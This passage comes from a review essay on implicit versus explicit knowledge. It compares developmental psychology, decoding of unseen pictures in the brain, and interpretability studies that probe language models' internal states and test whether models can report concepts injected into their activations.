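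They concentrated on a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3. Early in training, the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its descriptions had a correlation of only 0.25 with those choices. Later, the first correlation was 0.92 and the second was 0.83. The model had learned to act on the preferences before it could describe them accurately, and nobody had trained it on descriptions. Of all the results with networks, this is the most similar to the sequence Karmiloff-Smith found in children.

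Atkinson and colleagues then investigated what had changed. A language model processes its input through a series of layers, and when they removed the fine-tuning layer by layer, the results indicated that the preferences had moved five or six layers earlier. A smaller version with 14 billion parameters could not describe its preferences accurately after ordinary fine-tuning, but it did much better when fine-tuning changed only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. The researchers suggest that the model's existing means of putting information into words can use a preference only if the preference is available in an early enough layer. If so, the important change is in where the knowledge is, and its format need not change.

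The model might instead have learned two things in parallel, a habit of choosing and a separate fact such as "Gregor Samsa dislikes noise". To test this, the researchers compared 32 fine-tuned models that described their preferences accurately with 32 that did not. The parts that mattered for choosing and the parts that mattered for describing were more similar in the accurate models than in the inaccurate ones. Switching on only the parts most important for one task also reproduced more of the other task in the accurate models. This is good evidence of a shared source, at least on average, although the two groups overlapped.

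Other results make the parallel with children less exact. Google's large Gemma model learned to give accurate descriptions without the delay. When the researchers let Qwen3 write out its reasoning before answering, its descriptions were fairly accurate even early in training, though they tried this with only one training run. The early failure may therefore depend partly on how they asked, as in blindsight. The descriptions are also about characters, so a model that reports what Gregor Samsa wants has made the preference explicit as content without necessarily representing itself as the one who holds it.

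### Recoding from within

McClelland holds that a network achieves what Karmiloff-Smith described only if the recoding comes from the learner's own active and constructive process. He admits that Lampinen's work falls short, because Lampinen himself chose which changes the system would learn. The betting networks also fall short, because the researchers connected the second network to the first and told it which bets were good. The DREAM robots do more of the recoding themselves, but within stages that their designers laid out.

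Atkinson and colleagues' model comes closer, because its training rewarded only choices and accurate descriptions emerged anyway. But it could already put preferences into words, so it illustrates Dennett's view better than Karmiloff-Smith's. The researchers also kept supplying examples, and the model's choices were still improving while its descriptions caught up. Karmiloff-Smith's children went on reorganising their knowledge of articles they already used correctly, without anyone setting them a further task. To meet McClelland's criterion, a network would have to do the same with something it had already mastered.

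## Information a decoder can read but the subject does not report

Early in its training, Atkinson and colleagues' model acted on preferences that it could not yet describe, so anyone who relied on its descriptions would have missed them. Researchers can instead read internal states directly, and in both brains and language models they have found information that the person or model does not report. The interpretation of such a finding depends on how they read the states and how they asked for the report.

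### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher records three signals from a viewer's brain for each of many pictures, and knows which pictures show living things. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of these signals to classify each picture. If the signals for one picture are 2, 0.5 and 1, and the weights are 0.8, −1 and 0.3, the total is 1.6 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.4. This is above the probe's threshold of 1, so the probe classifies the picture as showing a living thing. Training adjusts the weights until the totals for pictures of living things tend to fall above the threshold and the totals for other pictures below it.

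The researcher then has to test the probe on recordings it was not trained on, because a probe with many weights can fit meaningless labels. For example, each layer of the language model Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 numbers for every token it reads. A linear probe with that many weights could fit almost any labelling of 1,600 training examples, even a random one.

The researcher supplies the labels, and the viewer's brain never receives them. A successful probe shows that some weighted sum of the signals predicts the label, but it doesn't show whether anything in the brain computes such a sum.

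### Pictures that viewers say they did not see

Mei, Santana and Soto (2022) searched brain recordings for traces of pictures that people reported not seeing, in *Informative neural representations of unseen contents during higher-order processing in human brains*. The recordings are open to other researchers, and Mei and Soto (2025) reanalysed them with a stricter test in *Brain Representation in Conscious and Unconscious Vision*.

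Seven people each completed 1,728 trials over six days in a brain scanner. On each trial, one of 96 grey pictures, half of animate things and half of inanimate ones, appeared briefly between two bursts of visual noise. The viewer judged whether the picture showed something animate or inanimate, then chose one of three ratings: no experience and just guessing, a brief glimpse, or a clear experience. The experimenters kept adjusting how long the pictures lasted so that viewers would often report seeing nothing. Pictures rated as unseen lasted 25 milliseconds on average, and those seen clearly lasted 47.

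Mei and Soto trained a linear classifier on scanner measurements of activity within a small sphere of brain tissue, and repeated this with the sphere centred on every part of the brain in turn. They trained each classifier on one person and tested it on another, which gave 42 combinations. Even on trials that viewers rated as unseen, the classifier distinguished animate from inanimate pictures better than chance in the ventral visual pathway, which handles object recognition, and in parts of the parietal and prefrontal cortex. A classifier trained on clearly seen pictures also worked on unseen ones, so seen and unseen pictures must produce partly similar patterns of activity.

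The effect was small. Mei and Soto measured it by the AUC, the probability that the classifier would score a randomly chosen animate trial higher than a randomly chosen inanimate one. A classifier that has learned nothing has an AUC of 0.5. The scale on their maps ended at 0.55, although some locations may have exceeded that value.

Three of the seven viewers also judged pictures correctly more often than chance even when they rated them as unseen, much like patients with blindsight. The other four did no better than chance according to permutation tests, which shuffle the data many times to estimate what scores luck alone would produce. In these four, Mei and Soto could still decode the category from visual and parietal areas, but no longer from prefrontal ones. With so few viewers, Mei and Soto may have missed a weak prefrontal effect.

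### Establishing that viewers were at chance

A viewer whose answers look like guesses may still have as much information as the classifier. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, an AUC of 0.55 corresponds to 53.5% correct answers. If a viewer rated 400 pictures as unseen and answered correctly at that rate, she would get about 214 right, rather than the 200 expected by chance. Someone who was guessing would do at least that well about 1 time in 11, so a standard test would not distinguish her from a guesser. An analysis that combines brain recordings from many pairs of viewers might still detect an effect of the same size.

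Meyen, Zerweck and colleagues (2020) argued in *Advancing Research on Unconscious Priming* that researchers need to compare how much information people's answers contain with how much their reaction times or brain activity contain before concluding that people process more than they can report. Researchers often draw this conclusion without the comparison, when the answers are close to chance but reaction times or brain activity show a clear effect.

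Stein, Kaiser and colleagues (2021), in *The human visual system differentially represents subjectively and objectively invisible stimuli*, provide better evidence that viewers can perform at chance while their brains still distinguish the pictures. They showed 43 people faces and houses for 16.7 milliseconds, with a mask before and after each picture. In half the trials, they adjusted the mask's contrast so that people would report seeing about half the pictures. In some of the other trials, they used the strongest possible mask.

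When people said that a picture in the adjusted trials was invisible, they could still tell faces from houses quite well. Their average sensitivity (d′) was 1.20, which corresponds to about 73% correct for someone with no preference for either answer. With the strongest mask, d′ was 0.02, almost exactly chance. Stein and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor showing that this result was about four times as likely if people were at chance as if they were above it, which is moderate evidence that they could not tell the pictures apart.

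Stein and colleagues compared people's brain activity when they were shown masked pictures with their activity when they clearly saw faces and houses. Even with the strongest mask, activity patterns in the primary visual cortex and in a region that responds to objects differed between faces and houses. Evidence of a difference was weak in the areas that represent faces and places more abstractly, but those areas held much clearer information when people merely reported seeing nothing. So brain activity differs between pictures that people say they cannot see and pictures that they cannot tell apart, and findings about one kind may not apply to the other.

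The strongest mask also avoids a problem with sorting trials by what people report. In *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness*, Fahrenfort, Johnson and colleagues (2025) asked people to detect a square in a rapid series of textures. In some blocks people lost a little money each time they missed a square, and in others each time they reported one that wasn't there. Changing the penalty barely affected how well they could detect squares, but it changed how sure they had to be before reporting one.

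When false reports cost money, people also called some fairly strong signals "unseen", so the researchers could decode more from the brain activity on "unseen" trials, although the pictures were the same. A four-step rating scale did not prevent this, even when people were told to choose the lowest rating only if they were completely certain there was no square. The ratings Mei and colleagues collected have the same weakness. Restricting the analysis to viewers who were at chance reduces the problem, and Stein and colleagues' strongest mask removes it, because trials with that mask counted as invisible whatever the viewer reported.

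### What the traces show

Even if a decoder can tell from brain activity whether a viewer was shown a face or a house, that does not show that anything in the viewer represents "this is a face". Faces and houses have different outlines, so a good classifier could tell the pictures apart without any brain data. Activity in the primary visual cortex may differ only because the shapes do. Decoding from areas that respond to objects is more informative, but these areas also respond to shape.

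On Dienes and Perner's account, a viewer who represents only the property, without linking it to anything on the screen, should still guess above chance. The three viewers who guessed well in Mei and colleagues' study fit this description, as do people in Stein and colleagues' adjusted trials. A viewer who is truly at chance does not reach even this lowest level, at least for any purpose the task tested.

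Unseen pictures may also leave less information in the brain than seen ones do. *Object relations are processed with, but not without, awareness* recorded electrical activity from the scalp while people were shown pairs of pictures. From about half a second onwards, a classifier could decode whether the two pictures were related, but only when people saw them. The brain may therefore retain a trace of an unseen picture without comparing it with another, though scalp recordings can easily miss weak activity.

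According to the global neuronal workspace theory, a content becomes conscious when a network that includes frontal and parietal areas makes it available to memory, speech and other processes. Mei and Soto found unseen content in those areas, so they drew the bolder conclusion that the areas probably do not have this role and may instead represent a person's own mental states, as higher-order theories propose. But information can be present in an area without reaching the rest of the brain. The prefrontal result, which matters most here, also disappeared when the decoding analysis included only the four viewers who performed at chance. A second analysis compared similarities between brain patterns with similarities between the same pictures in an image-recognition network. It did find a link in frontal and parietal areas for those four viewers, but the correlations were very small.

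### Asking a language model what a request needs

Researchers can record a language model's states exactly and ask it about any text, so they do not need a mask. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) studied requests that might require a tool such as a search engine or a booking system. They gave each request three labels, whose combinations form eight classes. The table shows how often a probe and the model itself, Llama 3.1 8B, gave the right label.

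| Requirement | What the two labels distinguish | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Whether the model already has the information or must look it up | 97.28% | 78.80% |
| Transformation | Whether finding the information is enough, or the request also needs work such as arithmetic or a comparison | 97.28% | 88.80% |
| World effect | Whether the request only asks for information or also changes something, such as making a booking | 99.24% | 98.04% |
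| All three correct | | 94.02% | 68.04% |

For example, asking which element has the symbol Fe needs no outside information, while asking for Cristiano Ronaldo's current club does. Choo and colleagues judged world effect by the literal meaning of the verbs. "Find a hotel" only asks for information, even if the person probably wants to book one, but "verify availability and book" changes something.

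The researchers took some requests from existing collections of test questions and had other language models write the rest. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked the labels. They trained the probes on 1,600 requests and tested them on 920. Of the test requests, 400 covered subjects kept out of this part of the training data, and 200 came from different collections.

Choo and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each requirement at each of Llama's 32 layers. The probes read the model's state at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer. The researchers used another 160 requests to choose the best layer for each requirement, which was layer 14 for source, 7 for transformation and 16 for world effect.

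The model gave its own answer in response to a four-shot prompt, which contained four solved examples and defined the three requirements and the rule about verbs. Only the probe was fully correct on 29.6% of the requests, and only the answer on 3.6%. It follows that both were correct on about 64% and neither on about 2%. The probe did almost as well on requests that the model answered wrongly (93% correct) as on those it answered correctly (95%), so most of the model's mistakes were not due to missing information.

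### How much of the gap comes from the labels

The probe had 1,600 labelled examples, while the model had a description and four examples. Since there are eight classes, at least half had no example in the prompt. A better test would fine-tune the model on the same 1,600 examples to state the labels, then compare its answers with the probe's.

Choo and colleagues' own comparisons suggest that most of the gap between the probe and Llama's answers reflects what a system can learn about these particular labels from many training examples. They also trained three classifiers that had no access to Llama's states and so could not use any knowledge hidden there. One counted words and pairs of words, one also counted short runs of letters, and one used a separate model that turns sentences into numbers. These classified between 83% and 86% of the requests correctly on all three requirements, compared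 with 68% for Llama's answers. The best of them accounts for about 18 of the 26 points between the probe and the answers.

The gap was also smallest for world effect, where the rule about verbs specifies exactly what to look for. It was largest for source, where the model has to determine whether it already has a fact or whether that fact might have changed. A clearer definition might improve the model's answers without changing what its states contain before it answers.

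The hidden states contain information that the text-only classifiers missed. Choo and colleagues tested 220 requests with misleading wording. One quotes a report called "Current Stock" and asks for a number already given in the request, so the model need not look anything up, although the word "current" suggests that it must. The probe was fully correct on only 60.45% of these requests, compared with 38.64% for the best text-only classifier. This is the best evidence that the probe was reading information the model had computed about the request's meaning.

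The researchers found similar results with three other models. The probes classified between 92.50% and 94.78% of the main test requests correctly, while the models' own answers were correct for between 54.35% and 69.46%. All four models are small, with seven to nine billion parameters, and none wrote out its reasoning before answering. Larger models that do so might answer much better.

### A test with meaningless labels

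A probe that reads a model's states may do the classifying itself. If a state records every word of a request, the probe can learn that "book" and "cancel" go with one label and "find" with another, even if the model has never grouped the words that way.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to check how well a probe can do by memorising labels. They trained probes to read a word's part of speech from a model's states, and trained the same kind of probe on a control task, in which each word had a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Nothing in the language predicts these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

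For world effect, a researcher could toss a coin for each verb and train a second probe on the results. "Book" might get heads, "cancel" tails and "find" heads. Here are invented figures for two kinds of probe, tested on new requests that contain the same verbs:

| | Real labels | Coin-toss labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple probe | 99% | 55% | 44 points |
| Powerful probe | 99% | 92% | 7 points |

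Guessing would give 50% accuracy in either task. The simple probe can hardly memorise verbs, so its success with the real labels suggests that the model's states already separate the two kinds of request. The powerful probe can learn almost any list of verbs, so its 99% accuracy is weak evidence about the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that low selectivity leaves it unclear whether a probe has relied on irrelevant features.

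Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than multilayer ones on parts of speech, at similar accuracy. This is one reason to prefer linear probes, though they compute only a weighted sum and may miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form.

A control task can also be too unlike the real one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best solution to a control task is memorisation. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences, but it has only one label in the control task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompting method scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points less than on real ones. This made it the least selective method by this measure, although the researchers' other tests had suggested the opposite. They questioned the assumption that a model's states cannot contain the random labels.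 One reason to doubt this assumption is that a state that identifies a word contains enough information to work out any label assigned to it.

Researchers can instead shuffle the labels between whole examples, which breaks their connection with individual words too. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports this test on a parity task, where the answer depends on whether a count is odd or even. Probes trained with real labels were right more than 99.9% of the time, while those trained with shuffled labels stayed within 0.2 points of 50%, so the training procedure does not produce high scores by itself. Shuffling is a weaker check than Hewitt and Liang's on whether the probe has learned a list of words.

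### Facts that a model ranks correctly but never states

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) used a probe to test whether language models contain facts that they do not state. The study asked three models about 1,700 facts, such as who wrote a book or which company made a product. These facts were not in the probe's training data, so the probe is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

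They defined knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. For each question, they paired every correct candidate with every incorrect one and calculated

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs.

K is 1 if every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one. The score can come from the model's behaviour or from a probe of its internal states, so K can measure either what the model expresses or what its states contain.

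One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. That Volvo is a bus, but BMW also makes an engine called the B58. The table shows how the model Gemma 2 9B scored six candidate answers.

| Candidate | Correct | Probability of producing it | Probability of "True" when asked if it is correct | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
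| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The model's most likely answer was "BMW", with a probability of about 76%, but the probe ranked both correct answers above the others. The probe's score is meant to be the probability that an answer is correct, though, and even "Volvo Buses" scored below 0.5, so the probe would have rejected all six candidates if it had to accept or reject each one. K can therefore be perfect even when the probe assigns a very low probability to the right answer.

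For every question, Gekhman and colleagues randomly sampled 1,000 answers from the model and also took its single most likely answer. They added the correct answer if it was not among these. They trained the linear probe on about 2,000 other questions, mostly ones the model had answered correctly, since the probe would have had nothing to find in the states for facts the model did not know.

In all three models and all four kinds of question, K was higher for the probe than for any measure of the model's behaviour. On average, the probe's score was 40% higher than the behavioural score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma. In about 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. In 7.2% of questions, the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

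These results are harder to dismiss than the gap in tool requests, because the probe has to identify the right answer to questions it was not trained on. The probe could still have learned general clues, such as which names sound like plausible record labels. The 9% figure also depends on a correct answer that the researchers supplied, while the model generated the wrong ones, so any systematic difference between the two could affect the ranking.

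Part of the gap also depends on how the researchers asked. Asking the model whether a given answer was correct always gave a higher K than measuring how likely the model was to produce it. Llama's gap was small because it did especially well when asked this way. Gekhman and colleagues compare the difference to the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which a person would recognise a word but cannot produce it. But a model that can correctly judge an answer when asked can report that knowledge, so the probe reveals hidden knowledge only where it ranks answers better than the model's own judgments do.

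Using the probe to choose answers improved accuracy only modestly. The model's most likely answer was correct 21.2% of the time, and choosing the probe's top-ranked answer out of 1,000 raised this to 23.7%. Adding the correct answer to the candidates raised it to 32.0%. The probe can recognise some answers that the model would almost never produce, but only if another source supplies them.

### Decoders with knowledge of their own

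A decoder that is itself a language model makes it even harder to tell where an answer comes from. Some methods feed one model's internal states into a second model, which answers questions about them. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested two such methods on facts such as a country's currency (*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, 2026). For comparison, they gave the second model the original text and the question, but no internal states.

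With Llama as both models, the better of the two methods answered 64% of the questions correctly, the same as the model that saw only the text. With Ministral, the method scored 61% and the text-only model 68%. The second model could apparently work out which country the text mentioned and supply the currency from its own memory. When Li and colleagues tested facts that the second model had learned and the first had not, the second often gave its own answer as if that answer came from the first. A linear probe has no comparable store of facts, which is another reason to prefer simple probes.

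### Information that nothing uses

Even a well-controlled probe may find information that plays no part in what the system does. Mei's thesis, *Assessing the representation of seen and unseen contents in human brains*, describes artificial networks that had to classify noisy pictures. Some networks failed completely, yet a separate classifier could still identify the kind of picture from their hidden units.

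Tracing where information goes is much harder in a brain, and Mei and Soto accept that decoding does not give a full understanding of how a brain represents something. They add that a representation may also have to guide behaviour, and masked pictures may do so only under some conditions. Choo and colleagues did not test whether the language model Llama uses the three requirements when it chooses a tool. To find out, researchers would have to change the states that the probes read and check whether the model then chooses differently.

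## Inserting a concept into a language model and asking whether it notices

When researchers insert a concept into a model's internal state, they know what is there and can check the model's account of itself against it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested Claude models this way at Anthropic, which develops them. Lindsey inserted the activation pattern for a word such as "bread" while a model was answering a question, and asked whether it detected an "injected thought".

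### From a word to a pattern

Lindsey first prompted the model with "Tell me about bread" and recorded the activations at one layer just before the answer began. Lindsey then subtracted the average activations for 100 other words, such as "desks" and "jackets", to get the pattern distinctive to "bread". Suppose the layer had only three units, with activations of 5, 1 and 2 for "bread" and 3, 1 and 4 on average. The pattern for "bread" would then be 2, 0 and −2. At an injection strength of 2, Lindsey would add twice this pattern (4, 0 and −4) to the units' activations while the model answered a later question.

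In the main experiment, Lindsey told the model in the prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half the trials, then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. Lindsey added the pattern from just before this question until the end of the answer. The prompt did not mention bread, so the model could not get the word from it.

A trial counted as a success only if the model answered coherently, said yes, and named the right concept, and did so only after claiming to detect something. The last condition excludes cases where the model writes about bread, for example, then reads its own words and infers that someone interfered.

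Lindsey tested 50 words on nine Claude models, inserting them at several layers and at strengths from 1 to 8. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best, succeeding about 20% of the time at the best settings. For Opus 4.1, the best layer was about two-thirds of the way through the model. When Lindsey inserted nothing, none of the released models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials.

To check whether an insertion simply makes a model more likely to say yes to anything, Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and found no increase in yes answers. Opus 4.1 also still detected 18% of insertions when the prompt let it talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, which suggests it wasn't saying yes just to get a chance to talk about the inserted concept.

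### Three kinds of answer

Dienes and Perner's hierarchy helps to sort the answers by how much the model would have to represent to give them.

| What the model does after an insertion | What it must represent |
|---|---|
| It denies detecting anything, then adds "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed" | The property "ocean" |
| Asked what it is thinking about, it names the inserted word | Possibly no more than the property |
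| It says that it detects an injected thought, and then names it | That it is in an unusual state, and that this state is about the word |

The ocean answer resembles that of the viewer who lists "butter" among milk products without knowing that the word had just flashed by. Naming a word when asked requires little more. Lindsey imagines stimulating a model so that it tends to say "love". The model begins its answer with the ordinary words "I am thinking about", and "love" is then the most likely next word. It could finish the sentence without first having represented its own state.

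A yes answer is harder to explain in this way, because "bread" has no obvious connection with "yes". But once the model has said yes, the same tendency could make it say "bread". An answer such as "I know that I am thinking about bread" may therefore combine a report that something is unusual with a word produced by that tendency. Lindsey's success rate counts only the whole answer, so it cannot separate the two. Lindsey also acknowledges that the experiments do not directly demonstrate that the model internally represents its own state.

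The model's use of "I" is weak evidence that it represents itself, because almost any answer to the prompt "Do you detect an injected thought?" will be in the first person.

### Thoughts, text and intentions

Two of Lindsey's other tests show that inserted concepts affect more than the next word. In one, Lindsey inserted a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence. At suitable strengths, Opus 4.1 could name the concept when asked what word it was thinking about. It could also repeat the sentence exactly when asked, so the insertion had not simply made it misread the sentence. Lindsey thinks the two requests may draw on information from different layers. If so, the model would not need to represent the concept as a thought and the sentence as text.

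In the other test, Lindsey wrote an out-of-place word into the model's answer and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models usually called it an accident. If Lindsey had inserted the matching concept before the word appeared, Opus 4.1 more often claimed the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Inserting the concept afterwards did not have this effect, so the answer depended on the model's earlier state, as a real report of an intention should. But the report was wrong about where the word came from, because the model had never planned to say it. This test worked best at a layer only slightly over halfway through the model, which suggests a different mechanism from the one behind the main result.

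### A general shift towards "yes"

Researchers outside Anthropic cannot alter Claude's activations, so the follow-ups below used open models. Those models and Opus 4.1 were all more than a year old by the end of 2026, so their rates may not hold for current models.

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. They inserted a concept while it processed a sentence and asked whether it had detected a thought there. After they corrected for the model's bias towards "no", it appeared to be right up to 97% of the time. But the insertion pushed the model towards "yes" by almost exactly the same amount when they asked unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999, so this model's "yes" answers are not evidence of detection.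 The correction also made the result look better than it was, because even at the strongest setting the average shift was too small to overcome the bias towards "no".

Hahami and colleagues then set two tasks that a model cannot solve just by becoming more likely to answer "yes". In the first, the model read ten sentences, one with an inserted concept, and had to give that sentence's number. It answered correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. In the second, two sentences had insertions of different strengths, and the model picked the stronger one up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both abilities disappeared when the researchers inserted the concept in later layers.

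So the model could use information about the change, but it may not have represented this as a change to itself. In the layer just after the insertion, all 32 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, shifted towards the altered sentence, much as a sudden movement draws a person's eye. If attention goes to sentence 7, "7" becomes a likely answer.

### Detecting something without knowing what

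Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's main experiment with 821 concepts on two models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Among coherent answers, Qwen detected up to 54% of insertions, depending on the layer, but named the right concept at most 14% of the time. For Llama, the highest rates were 32% and 13%. In a few dozen trials without an insertion, neither model claimed to detect one.

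Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 75% of those answers were "apple". It also answers "apple" almost every time it is asked to name a word. Qwen therefore seems to have detected that something was unusual and filled in a standard guess. If the mechanism behind the yes answer also identified the concept, the wrong answers should tend to resemble the concept the researchers had inserted.

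Three further results support this separation:

- The researchers replaced the model's "Ok." at the start of the conversation with the concept itself, such as "Bread." This raised correct naming by up to 18 percentage points in Qwen, but detection by at most 11.
- When they stopped the insertion just before the answer began, Qwen detected it about as often as before. With insertions in later layers, however, it mentioned the right concept much less.
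- Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer. Right ones came after 15 to 43 words on average, depending on the layer.

Dienes and Perner's ordering allows for a model that reports a thought without knowing its content, just as a person can know that a stranger has a name without knowing the name. The model might represent "there is something unusual here" while the concept "bread" is active separately, at the lowest level of the ordering.

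To test whether the yes answers were about the model itself, Lederman and Mahowald also asked whether the researcher had injected a thought into another model. For many insertion layers, Qwen answered yes about as often as when asked about itself. At other layers it answered yes more often about itself, but it still answered yes to some absurd questions. At one of these settings, it answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered yes more often when asked whether a thought had been injected into it than to any of these other questions, which is some evidence that it responds to its own state. But much of the raw detection rate comes from a tendency to answer yes to strange questions.

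### Switching off a default "no"

Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, studied how Google's Gemma 3 27B detects an inserted concept in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). They found features in the model's later layers, which they call gates, that promote the answer "no" by default. An inserted concept activates many features in earlier layers, which reduce the gates' activity. Different concepts activate different early features, but these act on the same gates. The answer therefore depends mostly on whether something is unusual, which would explain the wrong guesses of "apple".

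The researchers tested this by resetting the 200 most important gates to the values they have when no concept is inserted. Detection fell from about 40% to 10%. The model's ability to name the concept, when they made it begin with "Yes, I detect an injected thought", fell only from 58% to 46%. This is better evidence for two mechanisms than the pattern of wrong guesses, because resetting the gates reduced detection much more than naming.

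Macar and colleagues also tested whether some concepts are detected only because they point in a direction that means "yes". If a single direction accounted for detection, adding "bread minus snow" and adding its opposite, "snow minus bread", could not both lead to detection. But in 23% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the model detected both.

The ability to notice an inserted concept depends on how developers train the model after it has learned to predict text. Before this further training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in 42% of trials without an insertion, and about as often in trials with one. In OLMo, another open model, the ability first appeared when developers trained the model to prefer some answers to others, although that training did not involve inserted concepts.

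Further training can also hide a model's ability to notice an inserted concept. When the researchers removed a pattern that makes Gemma refuse requests, its detection rate for concepts inserted at a lower strength rose from 11% to 64%, while its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7%. They suggest that developers' training teaches models to deny having thoughts. Similarly, patients with blindsight can do better when invited to guess.

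### A signal that fades before the answer

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) inserted one of nine concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed an opening exchange with fixed wording, then removed the insertion before asking about it. The model had to rely on what it had stored from the exchange, and could not infer the concept from anything it had written.

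When the prompt only described the procedure, the average probability that the model said yes was 0.2% without an insertion and 0.3% with one. When the prompt also included the summary of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how earlier internal states can influence later text, the average rose to 0.8% without an insertion and 39.9% with one.

The researchers also converted the activations of each intermediate layer into words, as if it were the last layer. With the document, when a concept had been inserted, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% a few layers before the end, then dropped sharply. Testing only the final answer would miss most of this signal.

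The researchers tested whether the model could identify the inserted concept by asking it to choose from a numbered list of all nine concepts in random order. They measured its choices in bits of mutual information, which is how much a choice reduces uncertainty about the right answer. Guessing would give 0 bits and perfect identification would give 3.17. The best prompt gave 1.66 bits, measured just before the signal faded. The model almost always recognised "programming" but never recognised "cats" or "bread".

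With the prompt that revealed the most about the concept, the model could not tell whether anything had been inserted. This is the opposite of the apple answers, because the content was available but the model did not recognize that someone had put it there. Lederman and Mahowald had argued that such results show only that an insertion has lasting effects, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this.

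The wording of the prompt made a large difference. When the researchers asked only whether some concept seemed particularly salient and added meaningless filler text, the model's accuracy was 84%, averaged over trials with and without insertions. Telling the model falsely that they had fine-tuned its weights worked about as well as telling it the truth, so it probably could not identify what they had done. In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory document lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%. The document may therefore change how readily a model answers yes as much as what it can detect.

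### Does the model know more than an observer?

A model may report correctly without access to its internal states. Siyuan Song and colleagues proposed that a model introspects only if its report is more reliable than one an outsider could produce with no more computation and no special knowledge of the situation. This condition is called privileged access, and Lindsey also finds it compelling.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that some earlier evidence fails to meet this standard. In one earlier test, researchers measured how strongly a model's activations favoured a fact it had learned ("Paris" as the capital of France) over a false statement in the prompt ("Rome"). The model was shown examples and had to predict which of three groups each case would fall into. Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time about the strength of the true answer. A simple classifier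 was right 57% of the time, although it saw only the words in each case that corresponded to "France" and "Rome", before the model had processed them. The model could therefore have succeeded by learning something about the words.

Inserting a concept avoids this problem because the text stays the same. But Singh and colleagues also require second-order computation, meaning the report must come from a representation of another internal state. They point out that in Lindsey's trials, "my activations were altered" and "my state is unusual" are always true together. So they added trials with no insertion, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and wanted to relate everything to it.

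Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often called these prompts injected thoughts too. When the researchers offered "manipulation of the text" as a separate answer, neither model could reliably distinguish it from an injected thought. Llama tended to choose an injected thought, and Qwen tended to choose no interference.

These results are evidence against the claim that the models detect changes to their activations as such, but weaker evidence against self-knowledge in general. A prompt about an obsession does put the model in an unusual state, and when the only other option was to answer that nothing had happened, "injected thought" was arguably the better answer. Singh and colleagues themselves note that a system could monitor the content of its states without knowing where that content came from.

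Their other argument would apply even to a model that passed every test. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever its activations exceeded some threshold. Its reports would be reliable and it would have privileged access, but it wouldn't necessarily be monitoring its states as its own.

By Dienes and Perner's definition, however, the threshold would represent the alteration if a programmer built it for that purpose, just as a fuel light represents low fuel. The gates in Gemma are a harder case. Nobody inserted concepts during its training, so the gates must have developed for some other purpose. They may indicate something like "the answer to this question is no". If so, they carry information about an inserted concept without having the function of indicating one, and the top level of the hierarchy remains unproven.

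The defenders claim less than their critics ask them to show. Lindsey defines introspective awareness by what a model can do, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues say they have not shown that a model monitors its own states. Singh and colleagues accept that Lindsey's definition is functional, but object to the stronger reading that the word "introspective" suggests. They want evidence of a mechanism for self-report that researchers can separate from the processes it reports on, and they cite Macar and colleagues' work as a first step towards it.

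### Tools that put activations into words

Whether a model has privileged access to its own states depends on what an observer could find out about them, and some observers can now examine a model's activations with tools such as the two that Li and colleagues tested. Patchscopes copies the activation for a single token into a second run of a language model and prompts the model to say what the activation represents. Latent Interpretation Tuning copies the activations for the whole text into a second model that has been fine-tuned to answer questions about them. Lindsey does not count such methods as introspection, because the model in the second run processes the activations without recognizing them as internal states.

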